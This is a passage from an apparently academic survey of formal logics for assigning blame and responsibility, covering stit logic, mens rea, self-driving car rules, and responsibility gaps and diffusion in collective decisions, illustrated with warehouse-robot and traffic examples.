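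Conflicts can be hard to spot in advance. The following example adds concrete details to an abstract one from Kharraz and colleagues. One contract requires robot 0 to clear the loading bay and then forbids robot 1 to use the goods lift. Another requires robot 0 to scan a label or, failing that, to use the goods lift at the next step. The robots clear the bay, but neither tries to scan the label. Every action in this logic needs both robots, so the second contract now requires them to use the lift while the first forbids it.

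Under the logic, neither robot is to blame for the breach at the second step. That seems right for robot 1 but too lenient for robot 0, which got into the conflict by not trying to scan the label. If a person promised the same evening to two friends, we would not excuse them just because nobody could keep both promises.

### Duties that fall on a group

When a duty falls on a whole group, a breach does not identify a culprit. For example, if an editorial board must tell authors its decisions by a certain date and fails, the failure alone does not show which member is to blame.

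Royakkers, Grossi and Dignum, in *Organizational Structure and Responsibility* (2006), assign responsibility according to the group's plan. The plan divides the group's task into smaller tasks and gives each to a role, such as chair or reviewer. A member is responsible for the tasks given to their role and has to answer to the organisation if one fails.

The member responsible for a failure does not have to be the one who caused it. A member with authority over a subordinate can delegate a task, and the subordinate then has a duty to do it. But the member who delegated it is still responsible, because the plan has not changed. By the same reasoning, a supervisor whose job is to check the aisles would still be responsible for the check after delegating it to a robot.

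Royakkers and colleagues hold that a group member who fails in a task is blameworthy only if they knew about the task and were able to do it. In their example, the chair forgets to tell a reviewer that some reviews are due within a week. The reviewer's failure helps cause the delay, but the reviewer is not blameworthy. They also define a duty to pass on information that a colleague needs, so the chair can be blamed instead.

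The definition in words requires only that the person "could have known", but the formulas require actual knowledge. A reviewer who never opened the chair's email would be blameworthy under the wording but not under the formulas. The wording is better, since otherwise people could avoid blame by not reading their instructions.

The account also requires a plan. Making the plan and assigning the work are themselves tasks that somebody has to coordinate, which could require another plan. Royakkers and colleagues anticipate this regress but set it aside. So if the board never divided up the work, no member has a task to fail in under their definitions, even though having no plan may be the worst failure.

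Aldewereld, Dignum and Vasconcelos distinguish three sets of agents that a group norm affects: those it addresses, those who will act on it, and those responsible for ensuring the group complies. A rule that the night shift must keep the aisles clear might address twelve people, require one of them to move the boxes, and hold the supervisor responsible if the boxes stay there. Tamminga and Hindriks distinguish a person's obligations as an individual from their obligations as a member of a group.

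### Traffic law inside a car

A machine can follow all its instructions and still break the law. In *Correctness and Completeness of Programming Instructions for Traffic Circulation* (2021), Glavaničová and Pascucci examine what can go wrong when developers turn traffic rules into instructions for a self-driving car. They define two properties that the instructions should have:

- Instructions are correct if there is no relevant situation in which following them leads the car to break the rules.
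- Instructions are complete if they enable the car to comply with the rules in every relevant situation.

If the speed limit is 120 km/h, an instruction to stay below 100 is correct, as is one to stay below 80, but one to stay below 130 is incorrect. Instructions that cover speed limits but not level crossings might be correct, but they would be incomplete.

The car also needs a ranking of its rules by importance. Suppose a pedestrian in Italy steps into the road away from a crossing, and the car can avoid her only by moving into the emergency lane, which the Italian Highway Code reserves for emergency stops. Most human drivers would use the lane anyway, because they know that a life matters more. In the contract logic of Kharraz and colleagues, the duty to spare the pedestrian would conflict with the duty to keep out of the lane, so the car would not be blamed even if it hit her. Glavaničová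 and Pascucci avoid this by requiring the car's instructions to rank the rules as the law and ethics do.

Under one proposal, investigators would first check whether the car in an accident followed its instructions. If it did, they would check whether the original rules were consistent, then whether the instructions ranked them properly, and then whether the instructions captured the relevant ethical principles and traffic conventions. If it did not, they would look at the car's design, the other cars, the road and any unforeseen events.

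The answers suggest whom to hold responsible, though they do not settle it. If the rules are inconsistent, the experts who wrote them may be responsible. If traffic conventions are badly encoded, the developers may be, because the highway code states those conventions clearly. Glavaničová and Pascucci (2022), in *Applications of logic in the normative domain*, are more lenient when instructions fail to cover every situation in which an ethical principle might apply, since probably no list could. They also note that instructions often have to cover norms that traffic regulations do not contain.

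Some of the difficulty comes from the law's wording. Lawniczak and Benzmüller point to phrases in the AI Act such as "strictly necessary", which can be true to a greater or lesser degree. In *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, Sartor and Wyner (2025) work with part of the British Highway Code and propose one model of the rules for both human drivers and autonomous cars. A shared model might at least make it easier to see when a car departs from what other road users expect.

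Machines that learn after delivery raise a further problem, because Glavaničová and Pascucci count whatever norms a machine has learned as its instructions, even if no person wrote them. In the careful version of the warehouse accident, the robot's instructions may have been correct when it left the factory and become incorrect weeks later, when it learned to push low objects aside. Investigators would find the mismatch, but they would still have to ask whether the maker should have prevented it.

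### Too few parties and no state of mind

The contract logic has only two parties, while the warehouse accident involves at least a maker, a firm, a supervisor and a robot. Kharraz and colleagues expect that adding more parties will be easy. Writing the norms probably would be easy, but assigning the blame looks harder. If a load takes three robots to lift and only robot 0 tries, the present rule does not settle whether the other two are both to blame, or whether each is excused because the other did not try.

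The logic also assumes that both parties know the contract, and it cannot express what else they know. Article 20 of the AI Act applies to providers that consider, or have reason to consider, that their system does not comply. A provider with no reason for suspicion has no duty to act under Article 20, even if the system is faulty. A logic can state that rule only if it represents the provider's beliefs as well as the fault.

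Blame in this logic also does not depend on whether a party could have done better or what it meant to do. A robot with a flat battery, a robot that mistakes the package for a wall and a robot whose owner programmed it to sabotage the work all fail to lift the package, and all are equally to blame under the logic. Kharraz and colleagues say they are concerned with causation, not with intention or moral responsibility. They acknowledge that extensions of stit logic, which is built on the operator "the agent sees to it that", have a richer notion of blame.

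## Blame as bringing about the harm, knowingly or intentionally

To tell a robot with a flat battery from one that its owner programmed for sabotage, we need to ask whether each brought about the failed lift, and whether it did so knowingly or intentionally. Philosophers developed stit logic, the logic of "seeing to it that", to state such claims precisely.

### Moments, histories and choices

Stit logic represents time as a tree whose points are called moments. Each moment has only one past, but several futures may branch from it. A history is one complete path through the tree. When an agent acts, it rules out some of the histories that pass through the present moment. Its available choices partition those histories into groups that do not overlap.

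Here is a simplified version of the original warehouse accident. At one moment, the supervisor chooses a row and the robot chooses a column.

| | Robot drives past | Robot turns into the aisle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervisor watches | History 1: nobody is hurt | History 2: the supervisor presses the button and nobody is hurt |
| Supervisor reads the news | History 3: nobody is hurt | History 4: the worker is hurt |

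The supervisor limits the future to histories 3 and 4 by reading the news, and the robot limits it to 2 and 4 by turning. The logic requires every combination of choices to be possible, so neither agent can stop the other from making any choice open to it at that moment.

The formula [α]φ, "α sees to it that φ", is true if φ holds on every history in the group that α has chosen. □φ means φ is settled, that is, true on every history through the moment, and ◇φ means φ is true on at least one of them. Here s stands for the supervisor, r for the robot and h for "the worker gets hurt". We can now evaluate formulas on history 4, where the accident happens.

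| Formula | True on history 4? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| □h | No | Nobody is hurt on histories 1, 2 and 3 |
| [s]h | No | Reading also allows history 3 |
| [r]h | No | Turning also allows history 2 |
| ◇[s]¬h | Yes | Watching allows only histories 1 and 2 |
| ◇[r]¬h | Yes | Driving past allows only histories 1 and 3 |

So neither party alone sees to it that the worker gets hurt, but either could have seen to it that the worker did not. Together they do see to it that the worker gets hurt, because their combined choices leave only history 4.

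Although the robot hits the worker, it does not see to it that the worker is injured when it turns, because the supervisor might still press the button. Suppose that a few seconds later it is too late for the button to help, and the robot can either brake or drive on. If it drives on, every remaining history contains the injury, so [r]h is now true. Whoever applies the logic has to choose which moment to examine, and this choice can change the verdict.

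### The guilty mind

Criminal law usually requires a guilty mind (*mens rea*) as well as a guilty act. In *Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of 'Mens Rea'* (2009, final version 2011), Broersen lists five grades of *mens rea* from American law and tries to express them in a stit logic.

Broersen adds an operator K for knowledge. An agent knows something if it is true in every situation that the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one. K<sub>s</sub>[s]¬h means that the supervisor knowingly sees to it that the worker is not hurt. Agents cannot know what others are choosing at the same moment, so a supervisor who picks up the newspaper cannot know that the robot is about to turn, but can know that it might.

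Broersen also adds a sentence V, which means that a violation has occurred. An agent is obliged to do something if it is settled that failing to do it brings about V. The grades differ in what counts as failing. The table applies the grades to the duty to keep the worker safe.

| Grade | Meaning in law | What counts as a violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purposefully | The person aimed at the result | Not covered |
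| Knowingly | The person was certain of the result | K<sub>s</sub>[s]h: knowingly ensuring the injury |
| Recklessly | The person knowingly took an unlawful risk | ¬K<sub>s</sub>[s]¬h: not knowingly ensuring safety |
| Negligently | The person was unaware of the danger, but a reasonable person would have been aware | Same as strict liability |
| Strict liability | The person's state of mind is irrelevant | ¬[s]¬h: not ensuring safety |

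Broersen got the idea for a further grade from the formulas. It applies to someone who knows that they are not ensuring safety. In the revised version of the article, Broersen (2010) calls this grade "knowingly recklessly" and places it between "recklessly" and "knowingly".

The formula for recklessness does not quite fit the law. Broersen says that strict liability should allow the fewest excuses, but the formula for recklessness allows fewer. Suppose the supervisor is reading the news and does not notice that their elbow is resting on the stop button. The robot cannot move, so the supervisor ensures the worker's safety and breaks no strict duty. But the supervisor does not ensure it *knowingly*, which breaks the duty under the formula for recklessness.

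Negligence is harder to handle in the case of machines. Broersen groups it with strict liability because neither depends on what the person actually knew. But a maker can defend itself against a charge of negligence by showing that no reasonable company would have foreseen the danger, and this defence doesn't work under strict liability. Adding an imaginary reasonable agent with its own knowledge to the logic could fix this, but someone would still have to decide what that agent knows.

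Broersen left purposeful acts to other work, including *Making a Start with the stit Logic Analysis of Intentional Action* (2011). *A logical analysis of responsibility attribution* (Lorini, Longin and Mayor, 2014) distinguished what agents know before they choose, after they choose but before they learn what others have chosen, and after all the choices are public. It used these distinctions to analyse pride, moral disapproval and guilt, including guilt felt by a group. A supervisor who learns that the robot has turned only on hearing the worker scream may feel guilty then, but they learned this too late for it to affect their choice.

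### Six kinds of responsibility

*A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca, 2023) adds an operator I for intention and distinguishes three categories of responsibility. Causal responsibility requires only that the agent brought something about or let it happen. Informational responsibility also requires knowledge, and motivational responsibility further requires intention. Each category has an active form for contributions and a passive form for omissions.

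| Category and form | Formula | Plain reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal, active | [α]φ ∧ ◇[α]¬φ | α saw to it that φ, and could have prevented φ |
| Causal, passive | φ ∧ ◇[α]¬φ | φ happened, and α could have prevented it |
| Informational, active | K<sub>α</sub>[α]φ ∧ ◇K<sub>α</sub>[α]¬φ | α knowingly saw to it that φ, and could have knowingly prevented φ |
| Informational, passive | φ ∧ K<sub>α</sub>¬[α]¬φ ∧ ◇K<sub>α</sub>[α]¬φ | φ happened, α knew that it was not preventing φ, and α could have knowingly prevented it |
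| Motivational, active | K<sub>α</sub>[α]φ ∧ I<sub>α</sub>[α]φ ∧ ◇K<sub>α</sub>[α]¬φ | α knowingly and intentionally saw to it that φ, and could have knowingly prevented φ |
| Motivational, passive | φ ∧ K<sub>α</sub>¬[α]¬φ ∧ I<sub>α</sub>¬[α]¬φ ∧ ◇K<sub>α</sub>[α]¬φ | φ happened, α knowingly and intentionally did not prevent it, and α could have knowingly prevented it |

In the four-history example, both the supervisor and the robot are passively responsible for the injury in the causal sense, and neither is actively responsible. If the supervisor knew the robots were running, the supervisor is also passively responsible in the informational sense.

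The last part of each formula, about prevention, is important. In their earlier paper, Ramírez Abarca and Broersen defined passive causal responsibility as φ ∧ ¬[α]¬φ, meaning that φ happened and α did not prevent it. But if φ happened, nobody prevented it, so under that definition everyone in the model, including a customer a thousand miles from the warehouse, was causally responsible for everything that happened.

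The newer formulas can instead be too lenient, and Ramírez Abarca acknowledges this by calling the policy behind them "leniency on blameworthy agents". Suppose two gunmen shoot at the same person at the same moment, and either bullet would kill. Each sees to it that the victim dies, but neither could have seen to it that the victim lived, because the other might still have fired. So neither gunman is responsible for the death under any of the six formulas, which is a responsibility gap in the formal sense.

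Knowledge also does not come in degrees. A supervisor who suspects, but is not sure, that someone has switched the robots off does not *know* that reading the news leaves the worker in danger, so even a slight doubt removes informational responsibility. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen suggest using belief instead of knowledge, but they define belief as assigning a probability of exactly 1, so the doubt would still excuse the supervisor.

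Ramírez Abarca models intention as a set of situations that the agent aims to be in, and requires an agent's intentions to be consistent with one another. This definition has difficulty with side effects. Suppose a firm intends to run its robots at full speed and knows that doing so always damages workers' hearing. The axioms then imply that the firm intends the damage. Many people would say that the firm merely foresaw it, and criminal law often treats causing harm that one foresees as less serious than causing harm that one aims at.

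### Objective and subjective oughts

Whether an agent deserves blame for bringing about harm depends on what it ought to have done. Following Horty, Ramírez Abarca gives each history a number for how good it is. One choice dominates another if it is at least as good whatever the other agents do, and better in at least one case. An agent objectively ought to see to something if every undominated choice guarantees it.

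If the three safe histories are worth 1 and the one with the injury is worth 0, watching is as good as reading when the robot drives past and better when it turns. Watching is therefore the only undominated choice, and the supervisor ought to see to it that nobody gets hurt.

Subjective oughts work the same way, except that one choice must beat the other in all the situations the agent cannot tell apart. The two kinds of ought give four levels of blame, ordered from most to least serious.

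| Level | Objective duty? | Subjective duty? | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Watching robots that the supervisor knows are running |
| 2 | No | Yes | Watching robots that may be running, when someone has in fact switched them off |
| 3 | Yes | No | Pressing the left of two unmarked buttons, when only that one stops the robot |
| 4 | No | No | Choosing which newspaper to read |

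At level 3, the supervisor has a subjective duty to press one of the buttons, but not the left one in particular. At level 4, praise or blame applies only if the agent ought to have done the opposite. Within each level, blame is low if the agent is only causally responsible, higher if the agent also acted knowingly, and highest if the agent acted both knowingly and intentionally.

Ranking level 2 above level 3 seems right to me only for blame, because the supervisor who ignores robots that might be running has behaved worse than the one who presses the wrong unmarked button.

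A program that assigns blame in this way needs rules for deriving one formula from another. A system of such rules is sound if it proves only formulas that are true in every model, and complete if it proves all of them. Ramírez Abarca proved that the system for the main logic is sound, but whether it is complete was still an open problem in 2023. A variant with separate values for objective and subjective oughts has a sound and complete system, but it has to give up the principle that an agent never subjectively ought to do one thing and objectively ought to do the opposite.

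Programs can already check duties in some simpler stit logics. In an example from *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (2024), Yara has promised to return a hammer by noon, and walking would get her there in time. The paper's procedure finds a model in which she has to return the hammer but does not have to walk, since she could also drive. Similarly, a supervisor with a duty to prevent an injury does not have to press the stop button if shouting would work as well.

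### Contributing without ensuring

Glavaničová and Pascucci took a different approach in *Formal Analysis of Responsibility Attribution in a Multimodal Framework* (2019), which uses an operator for deliberate causal contribution and a procedure for resolving conflicts between sets of norms. In a later version, Glavaničová and Pascucci (2021), in *Alternative Semantics for Normative Reasoning with an Application to Regret and Responsibility*, hold an agent individually responsible for an outcome if, at some time in the past:

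1. The agent contributed to the outcome.
2. The agent could have avoided ever contributing to it.
3. The relevant set of norms prohibited the outcome for that agent.

These conditions give a better result because both gunmen meet them. Each could have avoided contributing to the death, even though neither could have prevented it. In the warehouse, the supervisor and the robot can both have contributed to the injury without either having guaranteed it.

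Deciding who contributed is difficult, and this logic takes that information as part of the model, so someone must supply it. Glavaničová and Pascucci also make what counts as a contribution relative to a set of norms. They quote Tony Honoré's example of a fatal road accident, whose cause might be internal bleeding, the driver's mistake, ice on the road or the local authority's lack of money to clear it, depending on the purpose of the inquiry. A firm's safety manual might likewise count the supervisor's inattention as a contribution to the accident but leave out the firm's decision to hire only one supervisor. The three conditions also do not mention knowledge or intention, so they cannot distinguish a careless contributor from a malicious one.

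### Intel's rules for self-driving cars

*A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2020) applies Horty's stit logic to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of six rules from Intel's Mobileye division meant to prevent all accidents if every car follows them. The rules include not hitting anyone from behind, not cutting in recklessly, and not taking right of way unless other drivers give it. The paper sets aside two of the rules as too vague to formalise.

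Shea-Blymyer and Abbas formulate the rule against hitting someone from behind as a duty not to deliberately ensure a collision. This replaces a duty to see to it that there is no collision, which a car cannot fulfil if a collision becomes unavoidable through no fault of its own. A car in that position does not break the new duty. But following too closely does not break it either, since the driver ahead may never brake and a collision is therefore not ensured. The new duty thus permits tailgating unless another rule forbids it.

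Their first version of the rule on right of way required each car either not to proceed or to have been given the right of way by all the others. If a car is skidding on a wet road and cannot help proceeding, this rule requires it to see to it that all the other cars give way, which it has no power to do. They solved this by giving the cars a joint duty to grant one of them the right of way, and forbidding each car to proceed without it.

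Their most serious criticism concerns accidents between other cars. Intel's proposal requires a car to avoid only accidents that involve itself. But a car that keeps braking for no reason may cause the car behind to brake too, and a third car may then hit the second. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas interpret the proposal as allowing a car to refrain from refraining from facilitating such an accident. In stit logic, refraining from refraining from something is equivalent to doing it, so on this interpretation the proposal would allow the car to facilitate the accident.

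The conclusion is reasonable, but the formula covers fewer cases than their examples suggest. It treats "facilitating" an accident as deliberately seeing to it that the accident happens. A car that brakes repeatedly does not usually guarantee a crash, because the drivers behind it may keep their distance. A rule against facilitating accidents would need something closer to Glavaničová and Pascucci's idea of contribution.

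The same logic can also determine what a car ought to do after it has broken a duty. In one example, a car ought to stay behind a slower one because overtaking risks a head-on collision. If it pulls out anyway, it ought to return to its lane quickly, because the histories in which it does so are better. No one has to write a separate rule for this. But the method also turns anything that all the best choices guarantee into a duty, even if it has nothing to do with safety, such as a certain level of energy use by the motor.

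### What a machine can know or intend

Ramírez Abarca (2023), in *Logics of Responsibility*, allows agents to be people, computer programs or robots, and describes them as goal-directed entities with mental states. But the formal definition of knowledge requires only a list of the situations that the agent cannot tell apart, so it does not require consciousness.

It is not obvious how to draw up this list for a robot. In the careful version of the warehouse accident, the robot treats a crouching worker as it would an empty carton. The two may produce quite different camera images, which the robot's software then classifies as low objects. If we go by the images, the robot can tell the situations apart, and so may know that it is about to hit a person. It cannot tell them apart if we go by the categories. Using the categories seems better for judging the robot's action, since the difference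 between the images had no effect on what it did. Using the images is more useful for judging the maker, because they show that the robot had the information it needed and the software failed to use it.

Intention is harder still to attribute to a robot. We could say that a robot intends whatever its designers built it to achieve, such as delivering shelves quickly. Then the robot did not intend to hurt the worker, and under these formulas it could be blamed at most for knowingly causing the harm. But a learning robot may come to pursue goals that nobody gave it, and the logic has no method for finding them because it takes a list of intentions as given and works out what follows.

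Meeting all the conditions in a formula does not show that a robot deserves moral blame. Sparrow could accept that a weapon knowingly and intentionally killed surrendering soldiers and still deny that anyone could fairly punish it. The formulas may be more useful for helping a robot decide what to do. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (2024) defines the responsibility that an agent *could* incur by making a choice, so a robot could use such a definition to rule out options before anyone gets hurt.

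### A developer who knew only the kind of risk

The maker of the warehouse robots probably knew that selling them would not guarantee everyone's safety, and that it could have prevented any injury by not selling them. This knowledge is enough for passive informational responsibility. But the same is true of nearly every company that makes cars, ladders or kitchen knives, so distinguishing guilty makers from innocent ones depends almost entirely on what the maker ought to have done.

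Dominance is a poor guide here. Suppose testing the robots is a loss of 1 unit, an injury is a loss of 1,000, and the test would prevent the injury. Skipping the test is better by 1 if no worker ever crouches in front of a robot, but testing is better by 999 if one does. Neither choice dominates the other, so by this standard the maker has no duty to test, however likely an injury is.

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021), in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, offer a better approach by basing oughts on what the agent believes to be probable. The agent ought to see to whatever is guaranteed by all the choices with the highest expected value. If the maker thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of an injury without the test, skipping it has an expected loss of 10, so the maker ought to test. If it thinks the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is only 0.1, and it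 has no duty to test.

This creates an incentive to remain ignorant, because a maker that never looks for dangers may sincerely believe that they are unlikely. People seem to take this into account when they assign blame. *The importance of epistemic intentions in ascription of responsibility* reports four studies in which people read short stories about someone who caused a bad outcome without foreseeing it. They judged that person's responsibility differently depending on why the person did not know.

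Stit logic can partly capture this by treating the maker's ignorance as an outcome. Let φ be "the maker does not know how its robots react to a crouching person". The maker saw to it that φ by skipping the test, and could have seen to it that ¬φ by running it. If it knew this when it skipped the test, it was actively responsible for its ignorance in the informational sense. We can then ask whether it ought to have found out, given how many people would be working near its robots.

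## Blame as the power to prevent the harm

The least demanding of Ramírez Abarca's six kinds of responsibility requires only that a harm happened and that the agent could have prevented it. Several computer scientists use a similar test without asking what the agent intended or which duty it broke. To apply it, they need only a description of what each agent could have done and a statement of which outcomes are bad.

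Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, define the test for agents who each act once, in a fixed order, knowing what the earlier ones did. An agent is responsible for a bad outcome if:

1. The bad outcome happened.
2. Given what the earlier agents had done, the agent had an action that would have prevented it whatever the later agents did.

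When agents act at the same time, the action must prevent the harm whatever the others do. When they act several times, a strategy (a plan for all of an agent's moves) replaces the single action.

### A yellow light and a polluted river

Naumov's uncle was approaching a junction when the light turned yellow. He braked, and a lorry hit his car from behind and broke his neck, though he later recovered. Jiang and Naumov assume that the lorry was too heavy to stop in time.

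| | Lorry driver brakes | Lorry driver continues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uncle brakes | Collision | Collision |
| Uncle continues | No collision | No collision |

Only the uncle could have prevented the collision, by driving on, so he alone is responsible, although he was trying to obey the law. This seems unfair, partly because the model starts at the yellow light. If it started a minute earlier, when the lorry driver could still have dropped back, both drivers would be responsible.

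In an example from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, two factories stand on a river, and the fish die only if both pollute it.

| | Factory B pollutes | Factory B does not pollute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factory A pollutes | Fish die | Fish live |
| Factory A does not pollute | Fish live | Fish live |

If both factories pollute, both are responsible, since either one alone could have saved the fish. This is diffusion of responsibility, where more than one agent is responsible for the same bad outcome. Jiang and Naumov consider it undesirable because each factory can blame the other, and people who share responsibility may each leave it to someone else to act.

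If a third factory also pollutes, and pollution from any two is enough to kill the fish, none of the three is to blame under the test. Fischer and Ravizza's test gives the same result in Björnsson's case of the poisoned lake.

### Changing the order of moves

The test can also leave a formal responsibility gap, in which no single agent is responsible for a bad outcome. Jiang and Naumov give the example of a salsa team, Ann, Bob and Charles, who each own a red, a white and a blue costume. At the opening ceremony, a woman and a man from the team must wear the same colour. The dancers forget to coordinate, and the organisers disqualify them because Ann arrives in red, Bob in white and Charles in blue. If they chose at the same time, none of them had a choice that was sure to prevent the disqualification, so none of them is responsible under the test.

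The gap disappears if they choose in turn and can see the earlier choices, but who is responsible depends on the order.

| Order of choosing | Who is responsible if the team is disqualified | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All at once | Nobody | No choice was sure to produce a match |
| Ann, Bob, Charles | Bob and Charles | Each could have matched Ann |
| Bob, Ann, Charles | Ann and Charles | Ann could have matched Bob, and Charles could have matched Ann |
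| Bob, Charles, Ann | Ann | Only Ann could make sure of a match |

If responsibility is diffused when agents all act at once, it is still diffused when they act in turn. A factory that can save the fish without knowing what the other factory will do can still save them when it does know.

A responsibility gap can remain even when agents choose one after another. In many American states, for example, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both a state board and the governor support it.

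| | Governor refuses | Governor grants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Board refuses | Prisoner dies | Prisoner dies |
| Board supports | Prisoner dies | Prisoner lives |

Suppose the board and the governor both refuse, and a DNA test later proves that the prisoner was innocent. If they decided at the same time, neither could have guaranteed the prisoner's survival. In practice the board decides first. It cannot guarantee survival because the governor might still refuse. Once the board has refused, the governor can do nothing, so nobody is responsible. Reversing the order gives the same result because the two parties have the same powers.

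Qi Shi uses a real clemency case in *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (2023). In January 2015, Montana's House of Representatives approved a bill changing the state's clemency procedure, which Shi notes removed the potential responsibility gap, perhaps unintentionally. The governor granted clemency to Beach, the prisoner, that November. Giving the governor the final decision whatever the board recommends is one way to close such a gap, since the governor could then always save the prisoner.

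The clemency case also exposes a weakness in the definition. Suppose the two decide at the same time, the governor grants clemency and the board refuses. The board's refusal decided the outcome, yet under the definition the board is not to blame, because the governor might have refused. Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks*, mention an alternative test, under which an agent is to blame if it could have avoided the outcome with the other agents' actions held fixed. The board is to blame under that test. But if both refuse, neither is to blame, since neither could have saved the prisoner while the other refused. Under an account based on seeing to it that something happens, both would be responsible in that case, because either refusal guarantees the execution.

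### Vetoes, committees and dictators

Some researchers have asked whether one can design a decision procedure that avoids gaps or diffusion of responsibility altogether. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) take the American veto as an example. Congress passes a bill to fund AI research, the President vetoes it, and Congress fails to override the veto. Both are responsible for the bill's failure, because the President could have signed it and Congress could have overridden the veto.

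An agent is a "dictator" at some step if, from that step on, it can guarantee any of the possible outcomes. Congress is a dictator from the start, because it can reject a bill outright or pass it twice. An "elected dictatorship" is a procedure in which every possible course of events includes a step where some agent is a dictator. The dictator can be a different agent in each course of events, and the procedure need not involve an election.

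Naumov and Tao prove that with two agents, diffusion is avoidable only if one of them is a dictator from the start. With more agents, any procedure without diffusion must be an elected dictatorship, in which one agent always ends up deciding alone. In one of their examples, nobody controls the result from the start. A colonial assembly sends a bill to either the governor or the king, and the governor can return it to the assembly for a final vote or pass it to the king for a final decision.

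The result for two agents follows from the general one. If every course of events includes a dictator, the two agents are in effect racing to become one. When two players take turns in a race that cannot end in a draw, one of them has a winning strategy from the start, so that player can guarantee any outcome.

These theorems cover only agents who take turns and know all the earlier moves. A secret majority vote among three people has no dictator and no diffusion, but only because nobody is responsible for anything. A companion paper, *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025), uses such a vote to describe a dean who hands an unpopular decision to a committee. No committee member can guarantee either result, so none of them is responsible. The dean is responsible whatever the committee decides, because the dean could have decided alone.

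The companion paper proves that for yes-or-no decisions with perfect information, a procedure has no gaps if and only if it is an elected dictatorship. The theorem allows agents to act at the same time. It fails if there is a third possible outcome, because an agent may be able to rule out any one of the three without being able to guarantee any of them.

The two factories are consistent with this theorem, even though neither is a dictator and Jiang and Naumov say there is no gap, because the two papers define a gap differently. Jiang and Naumov require a responsible agent only for the bad outcome, while Naumov and Tao require one for every outcome. If the fish live, nobody is responsible for that, because neither factory could have guaranteed their death. The first definition is usually better for assigning blame, since nobody needs to be blamed when the fish live. The second is useful when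 either outcome might turn out to be the bad one. Naumov and Tao give the example of launching nuclear missiles, which requires an order from the President and two officers turning keys twelve feet apart. If the missiles are launched, all three people are responsible. If an enemy has attacked and the President fails to order a response, nobody is responsible, because the President could not make the officers turn their keys.

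Even on Jiang and Naumov's definition, a procedure that avoids both gaps and diffusion must still have a dictator. Suppose harm occurs and exactly one agent is responsible, having passed up an action that would have guaranteed safety. If the outcome was still open after that agent's move, some later agent must have been able to settle it either way, and that later agent could also be responsible for a harm. Avoiding diffusion therefore requires the responsible agent's move to settle the outcome, which means that agent had the power to decide it alone.

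Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees reached a related result in 2018 for committees that vote on several criteria. Suppose three managers will deploy a robot only if a majority finds it safe and a majority finds it useful. One thinks it is both, another thinks it is only safe, and the third thinks it is only useful. So they deploy it, although two of the three think it fails one of the criteria. Braham and van Hees allow that different people may be responsible for different aspects of such a decision, and they call this "fragmentation". They call responsibility gaps "voids". According to Jiang and Naumov, Braham and van Hees proved that any such procedure with neither voids nor fragmentation must be a dictatorship.

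These results depend on how one defines responsibility. Braham and van Hees use a causal test of whether an action was a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. Hein Duijf and Frederik Van De Putte instead ask whether each agent made its best effort, and they describe which committee procedures avoid gaps without mentioning dictators.

### Checking a large system

Tables like those above soon become too big to use. If forty robots each have two choices, a complete table needs more than a trillion entries. A logical formula can often describe the same system in far less space, so Jiang and Naumov studied how hard it is to find gaps and diffusion from the formula.

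There are no gaps if, *for every* way the agents might act and cause harm, *there is* an action one of them could have taken such that, *for every* way the later agents might respond, no harm follows. Checking this condition is a problem in the class Π3 because the condition alternates between "for every" and "there is" in three steps. Checking that there is no diffusion takes only two steps, so that problem is in Π2. For every harmful course of events and every pair of agents, at least one of the pair must have lacked a safe action, meaning that *for every* action it could have taken, *there is* a response that leads to harm.

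Jiang and Naumov prove that checking for gaps is Π3-complete and checking for diffusion is Π2-complete, which means that each is among the hardest problems in its class. Computer scientists generally believe that, whatever method is used, the time needed to solve such problems grows very rapidly with the size of the system in the worst cases. A particular warehouse might still be easy to check, especially if its rules are simple, but an engineer cannot rely on generating random designs and testing each one.

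Surprisingly, checking for both problems at once is easier than checking for gaps alone: it is Π2-complete. It is easier because the check again involves a dictator. Once the program finds an agent who can guarantee safety, it only has to confirm that nothing anyone does after that agent's move can change the outcome.

### Not knowing which action would help

Suppose Alice holds a long and a short straw, and Bob loses by drawing the wrong one. He could have drawn the other straw, which would have prevented the loss, but it would be absurd to blame him for not doing so. He is in the same position as the supervisor with two unmarked buttons.

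Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues (2019), in *Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information*, therefore count only strategies in which an agent does the same thing in situations it cannot tell apart. They also apply the test to groups. In their example, four leaders visiting a king have access to his wine. N has a pill with 1 gram of poison and E has one with 3 grams. W and S have pills with 3 and 5 grams of antidote, respectively. Each gram of antidote cancels a gram of poison, but 4 grams of either substance left over will kill. N and E act first, then W and S, and nobody sees what the others do. All four put their pills in the wine, and the king dies from the 4 grams of leftover antidote.

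No leader could have saved the king alone. But four groups could have, and none of them has a member it could do without.

| Group | What would have saved the king |
| --- | --- |
| N and S | Both keep their pills |
| E and S | Both keep their pills |
| W and S | W drops the pill in and S keeps the other |
| N, E and W | E drops the pill in and the other two keep theirs |

Yazdanpanah and colleagues hold these groups responsible and divide the responsibility among their members. This fills the gap but assumes that the members could have followed a joint plan. N and S acted separately, and neither could count on the other to withhold a pill. Holding them responsible as a pair seems fair only if they could have agreed on what to do, or should have tried to.

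Missing information also complicates the theorem about elected dictatorships. Naumov and Tao show that a procedure has no gaps if, in every course of events, someone at some point knows how to bring about either outcome. This condition is stronger than necessary. In some cases, it is enough that someone can bring about either outcome and knows how to bring about one of them. It is not enough when an elected office is filled by drawing straws and Bob may withdraw. Bob knows how to lose, by withdrawing, so he is responsible if he wins, but nobody is responsible if he draws the losing straw.

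### When no action is completely safe

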